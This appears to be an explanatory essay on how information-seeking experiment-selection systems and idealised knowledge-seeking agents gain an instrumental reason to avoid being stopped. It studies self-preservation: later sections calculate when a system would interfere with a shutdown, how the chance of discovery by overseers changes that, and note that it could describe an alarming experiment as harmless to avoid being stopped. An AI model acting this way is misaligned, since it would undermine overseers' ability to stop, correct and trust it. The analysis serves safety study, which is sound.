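# Why a System That Values Future Information May Avoid Being Stopped

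## What does it mean to value information over a whole campaign of experiments?

Computer programs now choose many of the experiments that automated laboratories run. Designers can set some of these programs to learn as much as possible from either the next experiment alone or a whole series. If the objective covers a whole series, stopping early means the system misses results that the objective counts. The objective therefore gives the system a reason to keep the series going, even though nobody built in a wish to survive. The strength of that reason depends on what the objective counts.

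Adam, a laboratory robot that went into service at the end of 2005, is a simple example of a machine that uses the results of its experiments to propose new ones. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes its work on yeast. Biologists knew that certain enzymes had to exist in yeast but did not know which genes encoded them. Adam's software searched a model of yeast metabolism and a database of genes for likely candidates, then planned growth tests on strains that lacked the candidate gene. Robotic arms and liquid handlers ran the tests, plate readers tracked the growth, and the software compared the growth curves with its predictions, updated its model and began another round. Adam could set up as many as 1,000 experiments a day, and a typical one ran for four days. It produced 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed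 12 of the hypotheses. It also reached one wrong conclusion, because its model left out a kind of control protein that could have explained the same growth pattern.

A series like this, in which each experiment depends on earlier results, is called a campaign. The word comes from the laboratories, and *Exploring self-driving labs for optoelectronic materials* (2026) uses it for long automated runs that need little human help.

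### Measuring what an experiment teaches

Before an experiment, the system assigns a probability to each possible answer to its question, and these probabilities are called the prior. When the result arrives, the system uses Bayes's rule to raise the probability of the answers that predicted it well and lower the rest. The updated probabilities are called the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next experiment.

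Entropy measures how much uncertainty such a set of probabilities contains. If the possible answers have probabilities p, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and a system that is certain of the answer has an entropy of zero. With eight equally likely hypotheses, the entropy is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Suppose a test comes out positive under four of the hypotheses and negative under the other four. Either result leaves four equally likely hypotheses, with an entropy of 2 bits, so the test yields 1 bit of information.

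The system has to choose before it knows the result, so it averages over the results it thinks possible. The average reduction in entropy is the expected information gain, a measure that the statistician Dennis Lindley pioneered in 1956:

expected gain = H(unknown) − average of H(unknown, given the result)

Rainforth, Foster and colleagues note in their 2023 review of the field, *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, that this quantity is the mutual information between the hypothesis and the result. It measures how much knowing the result would reduce uncertainty about the hypothesis, which is the same as how much knowing the true hypothesis would reduce uncertainty about the result.

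In the small case, a test that singles out one of the eight hypotheses yields 3 bits if it comes out positive, which happens one time in eight, and about 0.19 bits otherwise. Its expected gain is 0.54 bits, roughly half that of the even split. An even split with a result that is wrong one time in ten yields about 0.53 bits. For a quantity on a continuous scale with a bell-shaped probability distribution, halving the standard deviation gains one bit. *Active Fourier Spectroscopy* (Schröder, Howard and colleagues, 2025) uses the many-dimensional version of that rule to pick each next measurement of a light spectrum. The method concentrates on measurements where prior knowledge of the spectrum is weakest. If there is no prior knowledge, it reduces to the evenly spaced measurements that spectroscopists have always made.

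Two properties of expected gain matter for the argument about stopping. First, it is never negative. A single surprising result can leave a system less sure than before, but averaged over all the results the system considers possible, an experiment cannot increase uncertainty. Second, the system predicts the gain from its own model, so a gap in the model can make an experiment look more or less informative than it is. Adam's mistake shows how the same kind of gap can produce a confident wrong answer.

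AI systems now select experiments by expected information gain. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, trained a language model to estimate the probability that a biological hypothesis is true, and used its estimates to choose among sixteen candidate experiments. The first choice gained 0.155 bits on average, where a yes-or-no question can yield at most one bit. The best model that was simply asked to choose gained 0.062 bits, and a random pick gained 0.023. These results came from published data and not new laboratory work, but physical equipment can follow the same rule. *Neural Bayesian Online Calibration with Deficient Simulators for MADMAX Dark Matter Experiment* (2026) describes hardware that moves to its next setting partly according to expected information gain. Some proposals for safer scientific AI also rely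 on such selection, so it matters whether the aim of gaining information brings other aims with it.

### The next experiment or the whole series

One-step selection chooses the experiment with the highest expected information gain now and gives no weight to anything later. *PASOA* (2024), a paper on adaptive design, describes this rule as picking each experiment "as if it was the last one". A campaign-level objective is the total information expected from the present experiment and all later ones.

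The chain rule for mutual information connects the two. For an unknown θ and results y₁ to yₙ,

I(θ; y₁, …, yₙ) = I(θ; y₁) + I(θ; y₂ | y₁) + … + I(θ; yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The left side is the information in the whole data set, and the right side is the expected gain of each experiment, given what the earlier ones have shown. Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Design*, prove the corresponding result for a campaign in which a policy (a rule that turns past results into the next choice) selects every experiment. The derivation in *Policy-Based Bayesian Experimental Design for Non-Differentiable Implicit Models* (2022) uses the assumption that neither the unknown nor today's result depends on later experiments.

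With eight hypotheses, three successive even splits yield 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 bits and settle the question. Testing the hypotheses one at a time yields 0.54, then 0.52, then 0.49 bits on average, a total of 1.55 after three tests. Each test's gain has to be calculated given what the earlier ones have already shown. Running the same error-free test twice, for example, yields 1 bit and then nothing, so adding up the gains that each test would have had on its own gives the wrong total. No campaign can yield more than the initial 3 bits of uncertainty.

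Even when the gains from experiments add up, choosing the largest one each time often does not give the largest total, because an experiment can change how much later experiments reveal. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely and a precise meter would tell them apart, but there is a one-half probability that the meter is wired backwards. Reading the meter or checking the wiring alone gives 0 bits about the hypotheses, while doing both gives a full bit. If the laboratory also has a crude test that is right three times in four, worth 0.19 bits, one-step selection runs that test twice and ends with 0.33 bits. A system with a campaign-level objective and two experiments available checks the wiring first, although that check has no value unless another experiment follows it.

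This is an artificial case, and the evidence from working systems is less one-sided. Rainforth and colleagues report that policies trained on the total gain have done significantly better than one-step selection. The proposed reasons are that these policies look ahead and that they avoid errors from the approximate calculations older methods make between experiments. *PASOA* finds that methods which look ahead add complexity and do not always perform better. King (2026), one of Adam's builders, points out in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that finding the cheapest complete plan for telling a set of hypotheses apart is computationally intractable in general, so practical systems use approximations such as one-step information gain. Many machines that choose informative experiments therefore have no campaign-level objective. Many do not even have information as their main aim. According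 to King, Bayesian optimisation, the most widely used method in self-driving laboratories, mainly looks for the best material or reaction.

### How far ahead the objective looks

The horizon is the number of experiments that the objective includes. A horizon of one gives one-step selection. The usual mathematical treatment fixes the horizon in advance, say at fifty experiments, and gives a bit from the fiftieth the same weight as a bit from the first.

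A discount factor makes later information count for less. It is a number γ between 0 and 1, and each further step into the future multiplies the value of a bit by γ:

value = gain now + γ × next gain + γ² × the gain after that + …

If γ is 0, only the present experiment counts. If γ is 0.9, the three even splits are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 instead of 3, and a bit that lies ten experiments ahead is worth about 0.35. In the example with the doubtful meter, the wiring check becomes the better first move once γ passes roughly 0.22, so even a system that discounts the future fairly heavily would check the wiring first. If two campaigns end with equally informative data, discounting also makes the one that yielded its information sooner better, when they would otherwise be equally good.

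Discount factors are standard in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act in ways that collect reward. Rainforth and colleagues note that adaptive experimentation has the same mathematical form, with the expected information gain of each step as the reward. Results about reward-seeking agents can therefore apply to systems that run experiments, provided that both objectives weight the future in the same way.

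### Four ways for a campaign to end

Campaigns most commonly end at a planned stopping point. *Deciding when to stop*, a study of drug screening, gives two typical rules: stop when the budget runs out, or stop when the model's predicted accuracy is high enough. Adam's early work followed a rule of the second kind. According to *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*, Adam continued until it had matched every enzyme in the pathway under study to its gene, and it chose experiments to keep the total cost low. An extra experiment adds to that cost, but it counts as a benefit under an objective that adds up information, as long as there is anything left to learn. There usually is when people are ready to stop. For example, King cites BATCHIE, a system for choosing which drug combinations to test, which gave useful predictions for 206 drugs and 16 cell lines after about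 4% of the possible experiments.

The end of a campaign counts as planned only if the system's objective ends when the laboratory's schedule does. If the laboratory books fifty runs and the objective covers only those runs, the system loses nothing by stopping after the fiftieth. But if the objective has no horizon, stopping there loses the value of information from later runs, just as any other interruption would.

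In a shutdown, people switch the system off while its objective still counts further results. A failed run comes from the system's own action, such as heating the only sample until it decomposes or driving a robot arm into the one working instrument. King warns that an incorrect command to a physical laboratory can damage equipment and waste scarce materials. Both shutdowns and failed runs are terminations, because no more results arrive afterwards, and an objective that only adds up information does not distinguish between them. The people in the laboratory also want the instrument to survive, so a system that avoids failed runs mostly helps them, but one that avoids shutdowns works against their decision to stop it.

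A program that learns to play a video game continues after "game over", even though the reset looks like a termination. The episode (one play of the game) ends and play restarts from the beginning, but the program keeps what it has learned and goes on receiving observations. It loses its place in the game, which may be a significant setback if the unexplored levels are far from the start, and may otherwise hardly matter.

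### Wanting to continue and having a reason to continue

An instrumental incentive is a reason to bring about something that serves the objective but is not itself the objective. For example, a driver heading for the coast has a reason to keep fuel in the tank, but only until they arrive. A driver who wanted a full tank for its own sake would still want one after arriving.

Once three experiments have each halved a set of eight hypotheses, no uncertainty remains. A system that values only information about that question then gains nothing from a fourth experiment, so its objective gives it no reason to avoid shutdown. This distinguishes it from a system with a built-in drive to keep running, which would still have a reason. The incentive to avoid shutdown also disappears if the designer sets the discount factor to 0, even with all 3 bits still to be learned, because the objective then includes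 no future information that a later shutdown could prevent the system from gaining.

An incentive comes from a system's objective and does not by itself predict what the system will do. It can affect behaviour only if some of the available actions change the chance that the campaign continues and the system's model represents that effect. The program that Igoe and colleagues tested could only choose from a list of sixteen experiments, none of which affected whether the testing would continue.

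## Why does being stopped cost such a system anything, and how much?

When a campaign ends early, a system with a campaign-level objective loses the information that the remaining experiments would have brought. The amount of information lost is the continuation value. An experiment that might end the campaign puts this value at risk, so the system has a reason to choose a safer experiment even if it is less informative. A short calculation shows how much information the objective favours giving up for safety.

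### Adding the risk of termination to the plan

A system plans a campaign of experiments by working backwards from the last one. Nothing follows the last experiment, so the best choice is the one with the highest expected gain. One step earlier, the system adds two amounts for each candidate: what it expects to learn from the experiment, and what it could still learn from the resulting position. It repeats this addition at each earlier step, back to the present. The survey *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) gives the equations for this procedure. In the survey, a position includes the current probabilities of the hypotheses and the physical state of the equipment, such as the location of a mobile sensor.

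Those equations assume that every planned experiment takes place. Allowing for termination requires one more factor:

V = max over x of [ g(x) + γ × (1 − q(x)) × V′(x) ]

Here V is the value of the present position, x is a candidate experiment, g(x) is its expected information gain, and γ is the discount factor. The chance that x ends the campaign is q(x). The continuation value after x, averaged over its possible results, is V′(x). The formula assumes the system records the result of x before the campaign ends. The value after termination is zero because no more results arrive.

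Multiplying out the brackets separates the cost of the risk from everything else:

value of choosing x = g(x) + γ V′(x) − γ q(x) V′(x)

The last term is the expected loss from termination. Without it, the expression gives the value of a safe experiment. Suppose γ is 1 and 2 bits will remain to be learned after the experiment. A 10% chance of termination then reduces the experiment's value by 0.2 bits. The system does better with a safe experiment that leads to an equally good position, unless the safe one teaches at least 0.2 bits less. The loss is the product of γ, q and V′, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

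The idea of rewarding a program for information predates this way of planning for it. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a forerunner, Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition, which used information gain as an intrinsic reward, one that the program computes from its own learning. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber gave an early formal account of the summed version in *Planning to Be Surprised* (2011). They defined a "curiosity Q-value" as the total information an agent expects from an action and a set number of later ones. They proved that an agent with a fixed life span learns the most, on average, if it always takes the action with the highest curiosity Q-value. *VIME* (2016) later used the same kind of objective, a sum of reductions in uncertainty, to guide exploration in reinforcement learning.

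Termination already appears in the 2011 paper, as an interpretation of the discount factor. Sun and his co-authors suppose that at each step the agent may be "forced to leave the environment" with probability 1 − γ. Averaging over the two possibilities gives

(1 − γ) × gain now + γ × (gain now + later gains) = gain now + γ × later gains

which is the ordinary discounted total. A discount factor of 0.9 therefore has the same effect on the agent's plans as a 10% chance of removal after every experiment. This chance is the same whatever the agent does, so it gives the agent no reason to protect the campaign. That reason arises only when the chance of termination depends on which experiment the agent chooses, as q(x) does.

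### Why stopping has no advantage when experiments are free

Because no experiment has a negative expected gain, V cannot be negative. Stopping brings no further information, so its value is zero. If running experiments carries no penalty, continuing is therefore at least as good as stopping, and strictly better whenever some available experiment has a positive expected gain.

This holds on average, but not for every result. Suppose a laboratory believes that an instrument has a 10% chance of being faulty, an uncertainty of 0.47 bits. A diagnostic test is right nine times in ten. If the test reports a fault, the probability of a fault rises to 50% and the uncertainty rises by 0.53 bits, to 1 bit. If it reports no fault, the uncertainty falls by 0.37 bits. Because the second result is much more likely (82% against 18%), the test reduces uncertainty by 0.21 bits on average. Gureckis (2021),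 in *A Note About Negative Information*, traces this distinction between single results and the average to Lindley's 1956 paper.

Some systems instead measure each result by how far it moves their probabilities. This measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative, even for a single result. In the same example, it is 0.74 bits for the report of a fault and 0.10 bits for the report of no fault. The average is again 0.21 bits, so both measures lead to the same plans.

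A shutdown can also take away more expected information when it follows a surprising result, such as the report of a fault. Another test of the same quality would then have an expected gain of 0.53 bits, compared with only 0.03 bits after a report of no fault.

The guarantee that experiments reduce uncertainty on average holds only under the system's own beliefs. Gureckis notes that if those beliefs fit the world badly enough, real results can increase uncertainty even on average. The people running a laboratory may know that the system's model is wrong and that more data will only increase its uncertainty, which is a good reason to stop. The system's calculation cannot account for this, because it averages over the results its own model predicts.

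Adding up the measured changes in belief can also hide the problem. Sun and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations from a source whose true probabilities differed from the agent's starting estimate. The sum of the changes rose steadily, while the distance between the agent's current and original beliefs fluctuated and ended far below that sum. The two quantities agree only in expectation, under the agent's model. A system rewarded for each change would still be rewarded when a result moved its beliefs back towards their starting point.

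### A risky test and a safe one

A small example shows how much information a campaign-level objective can make a system give up. There are eight equally likely hypotheses, or 3 bits of uncertainty, and time for three rounds of testing. In the first round the system must choose between two tests:

- Test A separates four hypotheses from the other four, but after the system records the result there is a probability q that the equipment breaks and the campaign ends.
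- Test B is safe, but it separates only one hypothesis from the other seven.

All later tests are safe and split the remaining hypotheses as evenly as possible. There is no discounting.

One-step selection takes A whatever the value of q, because A has an expected gain of 1 bit and B only 0.544. The campaign totals are different. After A, four hypotheses remain and two more even splits would settle the question, so the continuation value is 2 bits. The system receives it with probability 1 − q:

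total for A = 1 + (1 − q) × 2 = 3 − 2q

After B, there is one chance in eight that the question is settled. Otherwise seven hypotheses remain. Two further tests divide them into three pairs and a single hypothesis, so the system ends with a pair it cannot separate in six of the original eight cases. A pair is one bit of uncertainty, which leaves 6/8 of a bit on average:

total for B = 3 − 0.75 = 2.25

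The totals are equal when 3 − 2q = 2.25, so q = 0.375. At any higher risk, a system that maximises the campaign total takes the less informative test, giving up 0.456 bits in the first round.

Huan and co-authors observe that a good choice of experiment can depend heavily on how many rounds remain, even when everything else is the same. The table shows this for tests A and B.

| Rounds available | Total if A comes first | Total if B comes first | B is better when q exceeds |
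|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.544 | never |
| 2 | 2 − q | 1.406 | 0.594 |
| 3 | 3 − 2q | 2.25 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 3 − 2q | 3 | 0 |

With four rounds, the safe route settles the question completely. The system then loses no information in the end by choosing test B, despite its lower gain, so it avoids test A if A carries even the smallest risk of termination. The incentive to avoid termination is therefore strongest, relative to the information given up, when the system has time to spare.

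Discounting has the opposite effect and favors A, because the safe test, B, provides its information later. With three rounds, B is better only when q exceeds 0.41 at γ = 0.9, or 0.75 at γ = 0.5. When γ is below about 0.38, the system chooses A even if A is certain to end the campaign.

The answer also depends on what the system loses. If the breakdown also destroys the result of test A, the total for A becomes (1 − q) × 3, and the threshold with three rounds falls from 0.375 to 0.25. One-step selection then avoids the risk too, once q exceeds 0.456, because the experiment might yield nothing. Engineers already design for this kind of loss. *Robust Optimal Experimental Design Accounting for Sensor Failure* (2026) gives each sensor a probability of failing, simulates many experiments with those failures, and compares the average performance of different sensor arrangements. This helps a designer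 protect the data from the present experiment, and it doesn't require valuing any later one.

The timing of the reward can matter even more. Some systems receive a reward after each experiment, and others receive a single reward at the end for everything they have learned. The two schemes give the same expected total if the campaign always reaches its proper end. But if a shutdown cancels the final reward, a system that has gained 2 of its 3 bits when people stop it loses the reward for all 3, instead of only the 1 it had yet to learn. Rewarding a system only on completion therefore gives it a reason to protect its past gains as well as its future ones.

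A campaign-level objective also affects the order of experiments. Suppose each of three tests halves the remaining hypotheses, whatever the order, and only one is risky. Running the risky test first gives 3 − 2q bits, running it second gives 3 − q, and running it last gives 3, so the system does best to leave it until the end. By then the continuation value is zero, so the objective gives the system no reason to protect the equipment. If the laboratory needs the instrument for another project afterwards, its interests then differ from the system's objective.

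### When less remains to learn

The incentive to avoid being stopped normally weakens as a campaign proceeds. If safe tests that each rule out half the remaining hypotheses settle the eight-hypothesis question, the continuation value falls from 2 bits after the first test to 1 after the second and zero after the third. A 30% risk of termination therefore reduces the expected future information by 0.6 bits in the first round, 0.3 in the second and nothing in the third. The loss cannot exceed the initial entropy.

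Unknown quantities on a continuous scale have no such ceiling. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber use the example of a coin with an unknown bias. The total information expected from flipping it grows without limit, with the logarithm of the number of flips, so each flip adds less than the one before. After about a hundred flips, the next one is expected to yield less than a hundredth of a bit. Another hundred would still yield about half a bit in total, because every doubling of the data adds roughly that amount. A system that considered only its next experiment would therefore find almost nothing left to gain, even when a long series of experiments still had considerable value.

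With no discounting and no final experiment, the expected total information gain is infinite however many times the system has already flipped the coin. The loss from a shutdown therefore never shrinks, but such a system also has trouble choosing between plans, since many of them have infinite value. A discount factor usually solves both problems. With γ = 0.9, the value of continuing after a hundred flips is less than a tenth of a bit. Discounting fails in one constructed case, where an agent gains access to new slot machines so quickly, and each new one offers so much more to learn, that even the discounted total is infinite. For the discounted value to be finite, there must be a limit on how much information the world contains or how fast it becomes available.

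How much a system loses by being stopped therefore depends on the breadth of its question. A system that counts only information about eight hypotheses soon has nothing to lose, but one whose objective covers anything it could find out about chemistry may still have nearly all of its continuation value after years of work. In that case, the argument for avoiding termination applies almost as strongly as it did at the start.

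### When the system cannot affect the risk, or does not model it

If every available experiment carries the same risk, the risk does not make the system choose a safer one. Suppose that tests A and B each carry a 30% chance of termination. Starting with A gives an expected 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.4 bits, and starting with B gives about 1.74. The system chooses A, as it would with no risk. It still loses the same expected information if people stop it, but that loss gives it no reason to choose one test over the other.

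The incentive also disappears if the system's model leaves out the possibility of termination, as models with a fixed horizon usually do. A system that plans fifty experiments and assumes all fifty will happen sets q to zero for each. It will choose a test that has a good chance of wrecking the equipment if that test looks informative. Leaving out termination therefore removes the incentive to avoid both shutdowns and accidents.

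An example in Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) shows how a technical choice can cause this. An agent is in one of two environments. One action reveals which it is with probability 0.1 and otherwise ends the environment. Another action produces an uninformative observation half the time and ends the environment the other half. Leike and Hutter's definitions of knowledge-seeking value rescale the observation probabilities to add up to one, which removes the chance of ending. The revealing action then appears certain to provide one bit of information, although it provides a tenth of a bit on average. Leike and Hutter use the example to defend the rescaling. Without it, an agent that seeks unpredictable observations picks the uninformative action, because the calculation counts the chance of the environment ending as something to learn.

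Planning far ahead also takes a lot of computation. In the exact method of Sun and colleagues, each extra step multiplies the computation by the number of actions times the number of possible results. With ten possible tests and two results each, looking ten steps ahead means following about ten trillion branches. Practical systems therefore use approximate continuation values, and the strength of their incentive to avoid being stopped depends on what the approximation includes.

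### When someone else can finish the work

The formula gives termination a value of zero because the system itself receives no more results. An objective can instead count what the laboratory learns, whoever learns it. If another system would take over after a shutdown, the cost of the risk becomes

γ × q × (information this system would have gained − information its successor will gain)

In the three-round example, if a replacement finishes the work with probability r after test A ends the first system's campaign, the total for A rises to 3 − 2q(1 − r). If r is one half, the system prefers B only when q exceeds 0.75. If r is above 0.625, A is at least as good as B even when A is certain to end the first system's part in the campaign. A successor with better instruments could make the difference in brackets negative, which would give the first system a reason to let it take over.

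This works only if the objective counts the successor's results and the system's model predicts that the successor will obtain them. An objective that adds up only the changes in the system's own probabilities leaves those results out, even if the designers think of the research as a joint effort. The second condition fails if the model predicts that people will abandon the project after switching the system off.

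An objective that counts other people's results distinguishes shutdowns from failed runs, unlike the simple objective. After a shutdown, someone else can still use the sample and the instrument. If the system destroys the only sample, nobody can finish the work, and the full continuation value is lost. Such an objective can therefore keep the reason to avoid accidents while weakening the reason to avoid being switched off.

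### When experiments cost more than they teach

Every laboratory experiment has a cost, though it is convenient to assume otherwise. Including that cost gives a definite answer to the question of when to stop, which statisticians have studied since the 1940s as optimal stopping. In *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949) considered a decision-maker who can at each stage either stop and act or make another observation at a cost. Acting on poor information also leads to losses, so the best time to stop depends on both those losses and the cost of observing.

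In *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design*, Cheng and Huan (2025) apply the same reasoning to campaigns that seek information. They prove that, for any given way of choosing experiments, the best rule is to stop exactly when the reward for stopping now is at least as large as the expected value of continuing. If the system has already received its reward for past experiments, stopping is worth zero, so it should stop when the information it still expects to gain, minus the costs, is worth zero or less.

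One of their test problems shows how much the cost of measuring matters. The system estimates an unknown number from up to four noisy measurements. Converted into bits, the four are worth about 3.18, 0.50, 0.29 and 0.21. When measurements are free, the best policy takes all four. If each costs the equivalent of 0.36 bits, it stops after two, and if each costs 0.72, it stops after one. The designer chooses how many bits a given amount of money or time counts for. If that number is too low, the system will value experiments that the laboratory would rather not pay for.

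The cost has this effect only if it is subtracted from the information. Some methods instead divide the information by the cost. *Designing Informative Actions* (Arxidin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) scores experiments proposed by AI research agents by their expected information per unit of cost, and gives a score of zero to any that exceed the budget. This is a sensible way to rank experiments within the budget, but a ratio of information to cost is never negative. An experiment that yields almost no information still has a positive score, so only the budget makes the agent stop. The score also leaves out the value of later experiments.

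Measurement costs can reverse the incentive to avoid being stopped. Suppose that a system must take all four measurements in the test problem at a cost of 0.72 bits each. After the first, the other three would together cost about 1.17 bits more than they were worth, so the system would do better if someone switched it off then. If one of the remaining measurements might break the equipment, that risk would be a reason to choose it. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a similar reversal for idealised agents, which seek their own termination when their rewards are all negative. A system that can end the campaign itself has no such reason to cause a breakdown, because it can avoid the remaining costs by stopping.

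A trained system may undervalue continuing, even when its objective gives it a strong reason to go on. Cheng and Huan found that their system could learn to stop too early. At the start of training it chose poor experiments, which taught it little, so it underestimated the value of continuing. It then stopped sooner and did not learn how informative the later stages could be. To correct this, they began training by overriding many of the system's decisions to stop, then gradually let it follow its own stopping rule.

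### From preferring to continue to acting against a shutdown

The argument so far supports the claim that a system can score higher if its campaign continues. We would need more support to conclude that the system will choose gentler experiments, and still more to conclude that it will interfere with the people who want to stop it.

A system prefers to continue whenever its continuation value is positive, but this preference may not affect what it does. For example, a program with only one experiment available at each step can have a large continuation value and no way to act on it.

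A system can choose gentler experiments only if the available tests differ in risk and its model represents the difference. The reduction in risk also has to be worth the information the system gives up. In the eight-hypothesis example, a system with three rounds accepts a risk of up to 37.5% before it changes its choice. But if two tests are equally informative now and lead to equally good positions, an exact maximiser chooses the less risky one, however small the difference.

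To act against a shutdown, a system needs an available action that makes people less likely to stop it, or less able to, and a model that connects the action with that effect. Many programs that choose experiments can only select a temperature or the next sample to test. A program that can also send messages, change settings or run its own code has many more possible actions, and some of them may affect whether the campaign continues. The objective favours such an action when

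γ × reduction in the chance of shutdown × continuation value > information lost by taking the action

Suppose again that there are eight hypotheses and that every round offers a safe test that splits the remaining ones evenly. People will stop the campaign after the first round with probability s, unless the system uses that round to prevent the shutdown, in which case it learns nothing in that round. With three rounds, preventing the shutdown leaves time for two tests and gives 2 bits, while testing normally gives an expected 1 + (1 − s) × 2 = 3 − 2s bits. Prevention is therefore better only if s is above one half. With four rounds, prevention leaves time for all three tests and gives 3 bits, so it is better at any positive s. If information is discounted by a factor of γ = 0.9 per round, the delay makes prevention less valuable, and with four rounds it is better only if s exceeds about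 0.16.

The risk of discovery can change whether interference is the better choice. Suppose that people notice the interference with probability d and immediately end the campaign. With four rounds and no discounting, interference now gives 3 × (1 − d) bits, and it is better only if s, the chance of being stopped, is more than 1.5 × d. If the chance of discovery is 20%, for example, s must be above 30%. A higher continuation value increases what the system loses from a shutdown, but it also increases what the system loses if it is caught, which is why supervision reduces the incentive to interfere.

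A system can sometimes avoid a shutdown without taking a separate action. People may stop a campaign because a particular experiment alarms them, in which case their likely reaction is part of q(x). A system that models this has a reason to choose experiments that people will accept, which is usually what they want. But if its objective counts only information, it has an equal reason to describe an alarming experiment so that it sounds harmless, provided that the description lowers q by the same amount.

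## What do formal models say about an ideal knowledge-seeking agent that can die?

The examples so far gave the system a short list of hypotheses and a known risk for each experiment. Theorists have also studied agents that start with almost no knowledge of their world but have unlimited computing power. Nobody can build such an agent, but it is useful to study because its choices come from its objective and beliefs, not from poor planning.

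The standard model is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. In each cycle, AIXI chooses an action, then receives a percept, made up of an observation and a numerical reward. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce and gives each a starting weight of 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so simpler environments start with more weight. AIXI updates the weights by Bayes's rule and picks the action with the highest expected total of future rewards. *AIXIjs* (2017), a guide to agents of this family, notes that AIXI can explore too little and keep a poor policy permanently, because at some point it calculates that further exploration is not worth the reward it gives up.

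### Replacing reward with knowledge

Orseau removed the reward in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011). His agent's only goal is to explore its world, so it needs no teacher to set it tasks. He placed it halfway between AIXI and Solomonoff induction, which takes no actions and only predicts a sequence by weighing all the programs that could have produced it.

There are two main kinds of knowledge-seeking agent. Write e for a sequence of percepts up to the end of the agent's planned lifetime, ν(e) for the probability that environment ν gives to it, w for the weight of each environment, and ξ(e) for the weighted average over all environments. All these probabilities depend on the actions the agent plans to take. Leaving out the chance of ending, the definitions that Leike and Hutter give come to

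entropy-seeking value = −Σₑ ξ(e) log₂ ξ(e)

information-seeking value = Σ_ν w_ν Σₑ ν(e) log₂ [ν(e) / ξ(e)]

An entropy-seeking agent looks for percepts that it cannot predict. An information-seeking agent maximises the information it expects to gain over its lifetime about which environment it is in. This expected gain equals the entropy-seeking agent's value minus the unpredictability that would remain if the agent knew its environment, which is pure noise.

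Suppose one button flips a fair coin and another runs a test that correctly tells two equally likely environments apart 90% of the time. The entropy seeker values each result at 1 bit, while the information seeker values the coin flip at 0 bits and the test at 0.53 bits. If the first button rolled an eight-sided die instead, the entropy seeker would prefer it to the test and keep choosing it indefinitely. In a world without noise, the two agents assign the same values.

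*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines the information seeker for worlds with noise. It shows that the agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take, and that it avoids actions leading to inescapable traps. The result about traps resembles the argument about termination, since a trap where nothing remains to be learned has a continuation value of zero.

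However, the agent can only avoid a trap that it suspects. If it is unsure whether a door leads to a trap, opening the door would also settle that question. Without discounting, the agent therefore leaves the door until last, like the risky test in a campaign, but eventually goes through it to find out.

Some of the best-known guarantees for these agents do not ensure survival. Orseau proved that his agent is asymptotically optimal for certain planning horizons, meaning that in the long run it does as well as any policy could from its current position. *AIXIjs* points out that every policy meets that standard once the agent is in a trap, because all policies then do equally well.

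An ideal agent of this kind also has a much larger continuation value than a system with eight hypotheses. For example, *AIXIjs* describes the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No observation before Tuesday can rule this out, and a similar hypothesis exists for every later date. An agent that considers all computable environments therefore always has more to learn by continuing.

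### When the environment can rewrite the agent

AIXI treats its own program as outside the world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen but is not part of the game. Such an agent cannot foresee that something in the world might alter its program.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) drops this assumption. In its model, the agent's code is part of the environment, which can read and overwrite it. The agent dies when other code replaces its own, although percepts keep arriving and the new code keeps acting. The paper also gives the agent a "delusion box", a device that lets it change its inputs before it receives them.

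They compared four agents, which differ in what they maximise:

- The reward seeker maximises the reward signal in its percepts.
- The goal seeker gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached a fixed goal, and favours reaching it early.
- The prediction seeker gets 1 each time it correctly predicts its next input.
- The knowledge seeker tries to rule out as many environments as possible by a set time in the future.

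The first three agents have a use for the delusion box. The reward seeker can set it to show the maximum reward forever. Ring and Orseau calculate that it will do so, at the latest, once the probability it assigns to the box existing exceeds 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it would otherwise get. If r is one half, the threshold is two thirds. The prediction seeker can use the box to feed itself a sequence it already knows. The knowledge seeker gains nothing from doing this, because it learns nothing about the world from inputs it has written itself.

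The box makes the reward seeker behave like an agent designed only to survive. Once its reward is permanently at the maximum, the agent can lose it only if something replaces its code, so its utility is 1 whenever its code is intact, the same as a survival agent's. Ring and Orseau derive this for a special case in which the agent already knows its environment and the only other program that can replace its own is a "simpleton" that repeats a single action and sets the box to output zero. They suggest that agents that still have to learn about their environment would behave similarly. The prediction seeker also comes to resemble a survival agent, but it faces a dilemma because its invented inputs hide the dangers it needs to see. How the goal seeker behaves depends on its goal.

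In "Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents", the knowledge seeker "also tries to survive" because it must keep its code in order to go on choosing actions intelligently. The threat of death makes it "somewhat more timorous". The paper's claim that only this agent behaves as expected means that it keeps investigating the real world and does not deceive itself, not that it is indifferent to being replaced.

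They also argue that the knowledge-seeking agent is not merely a survival agent. They use a simpler, related agent to show this, one that gets a utility of 1 whenever an input surprises it. If replacement makes every input predictable, this agent must survive to be surprised. But surviving does not guarantee surprises, so the agent must also look for them. Survival is a means for this agent, which fits the account of an instrumental incentive.

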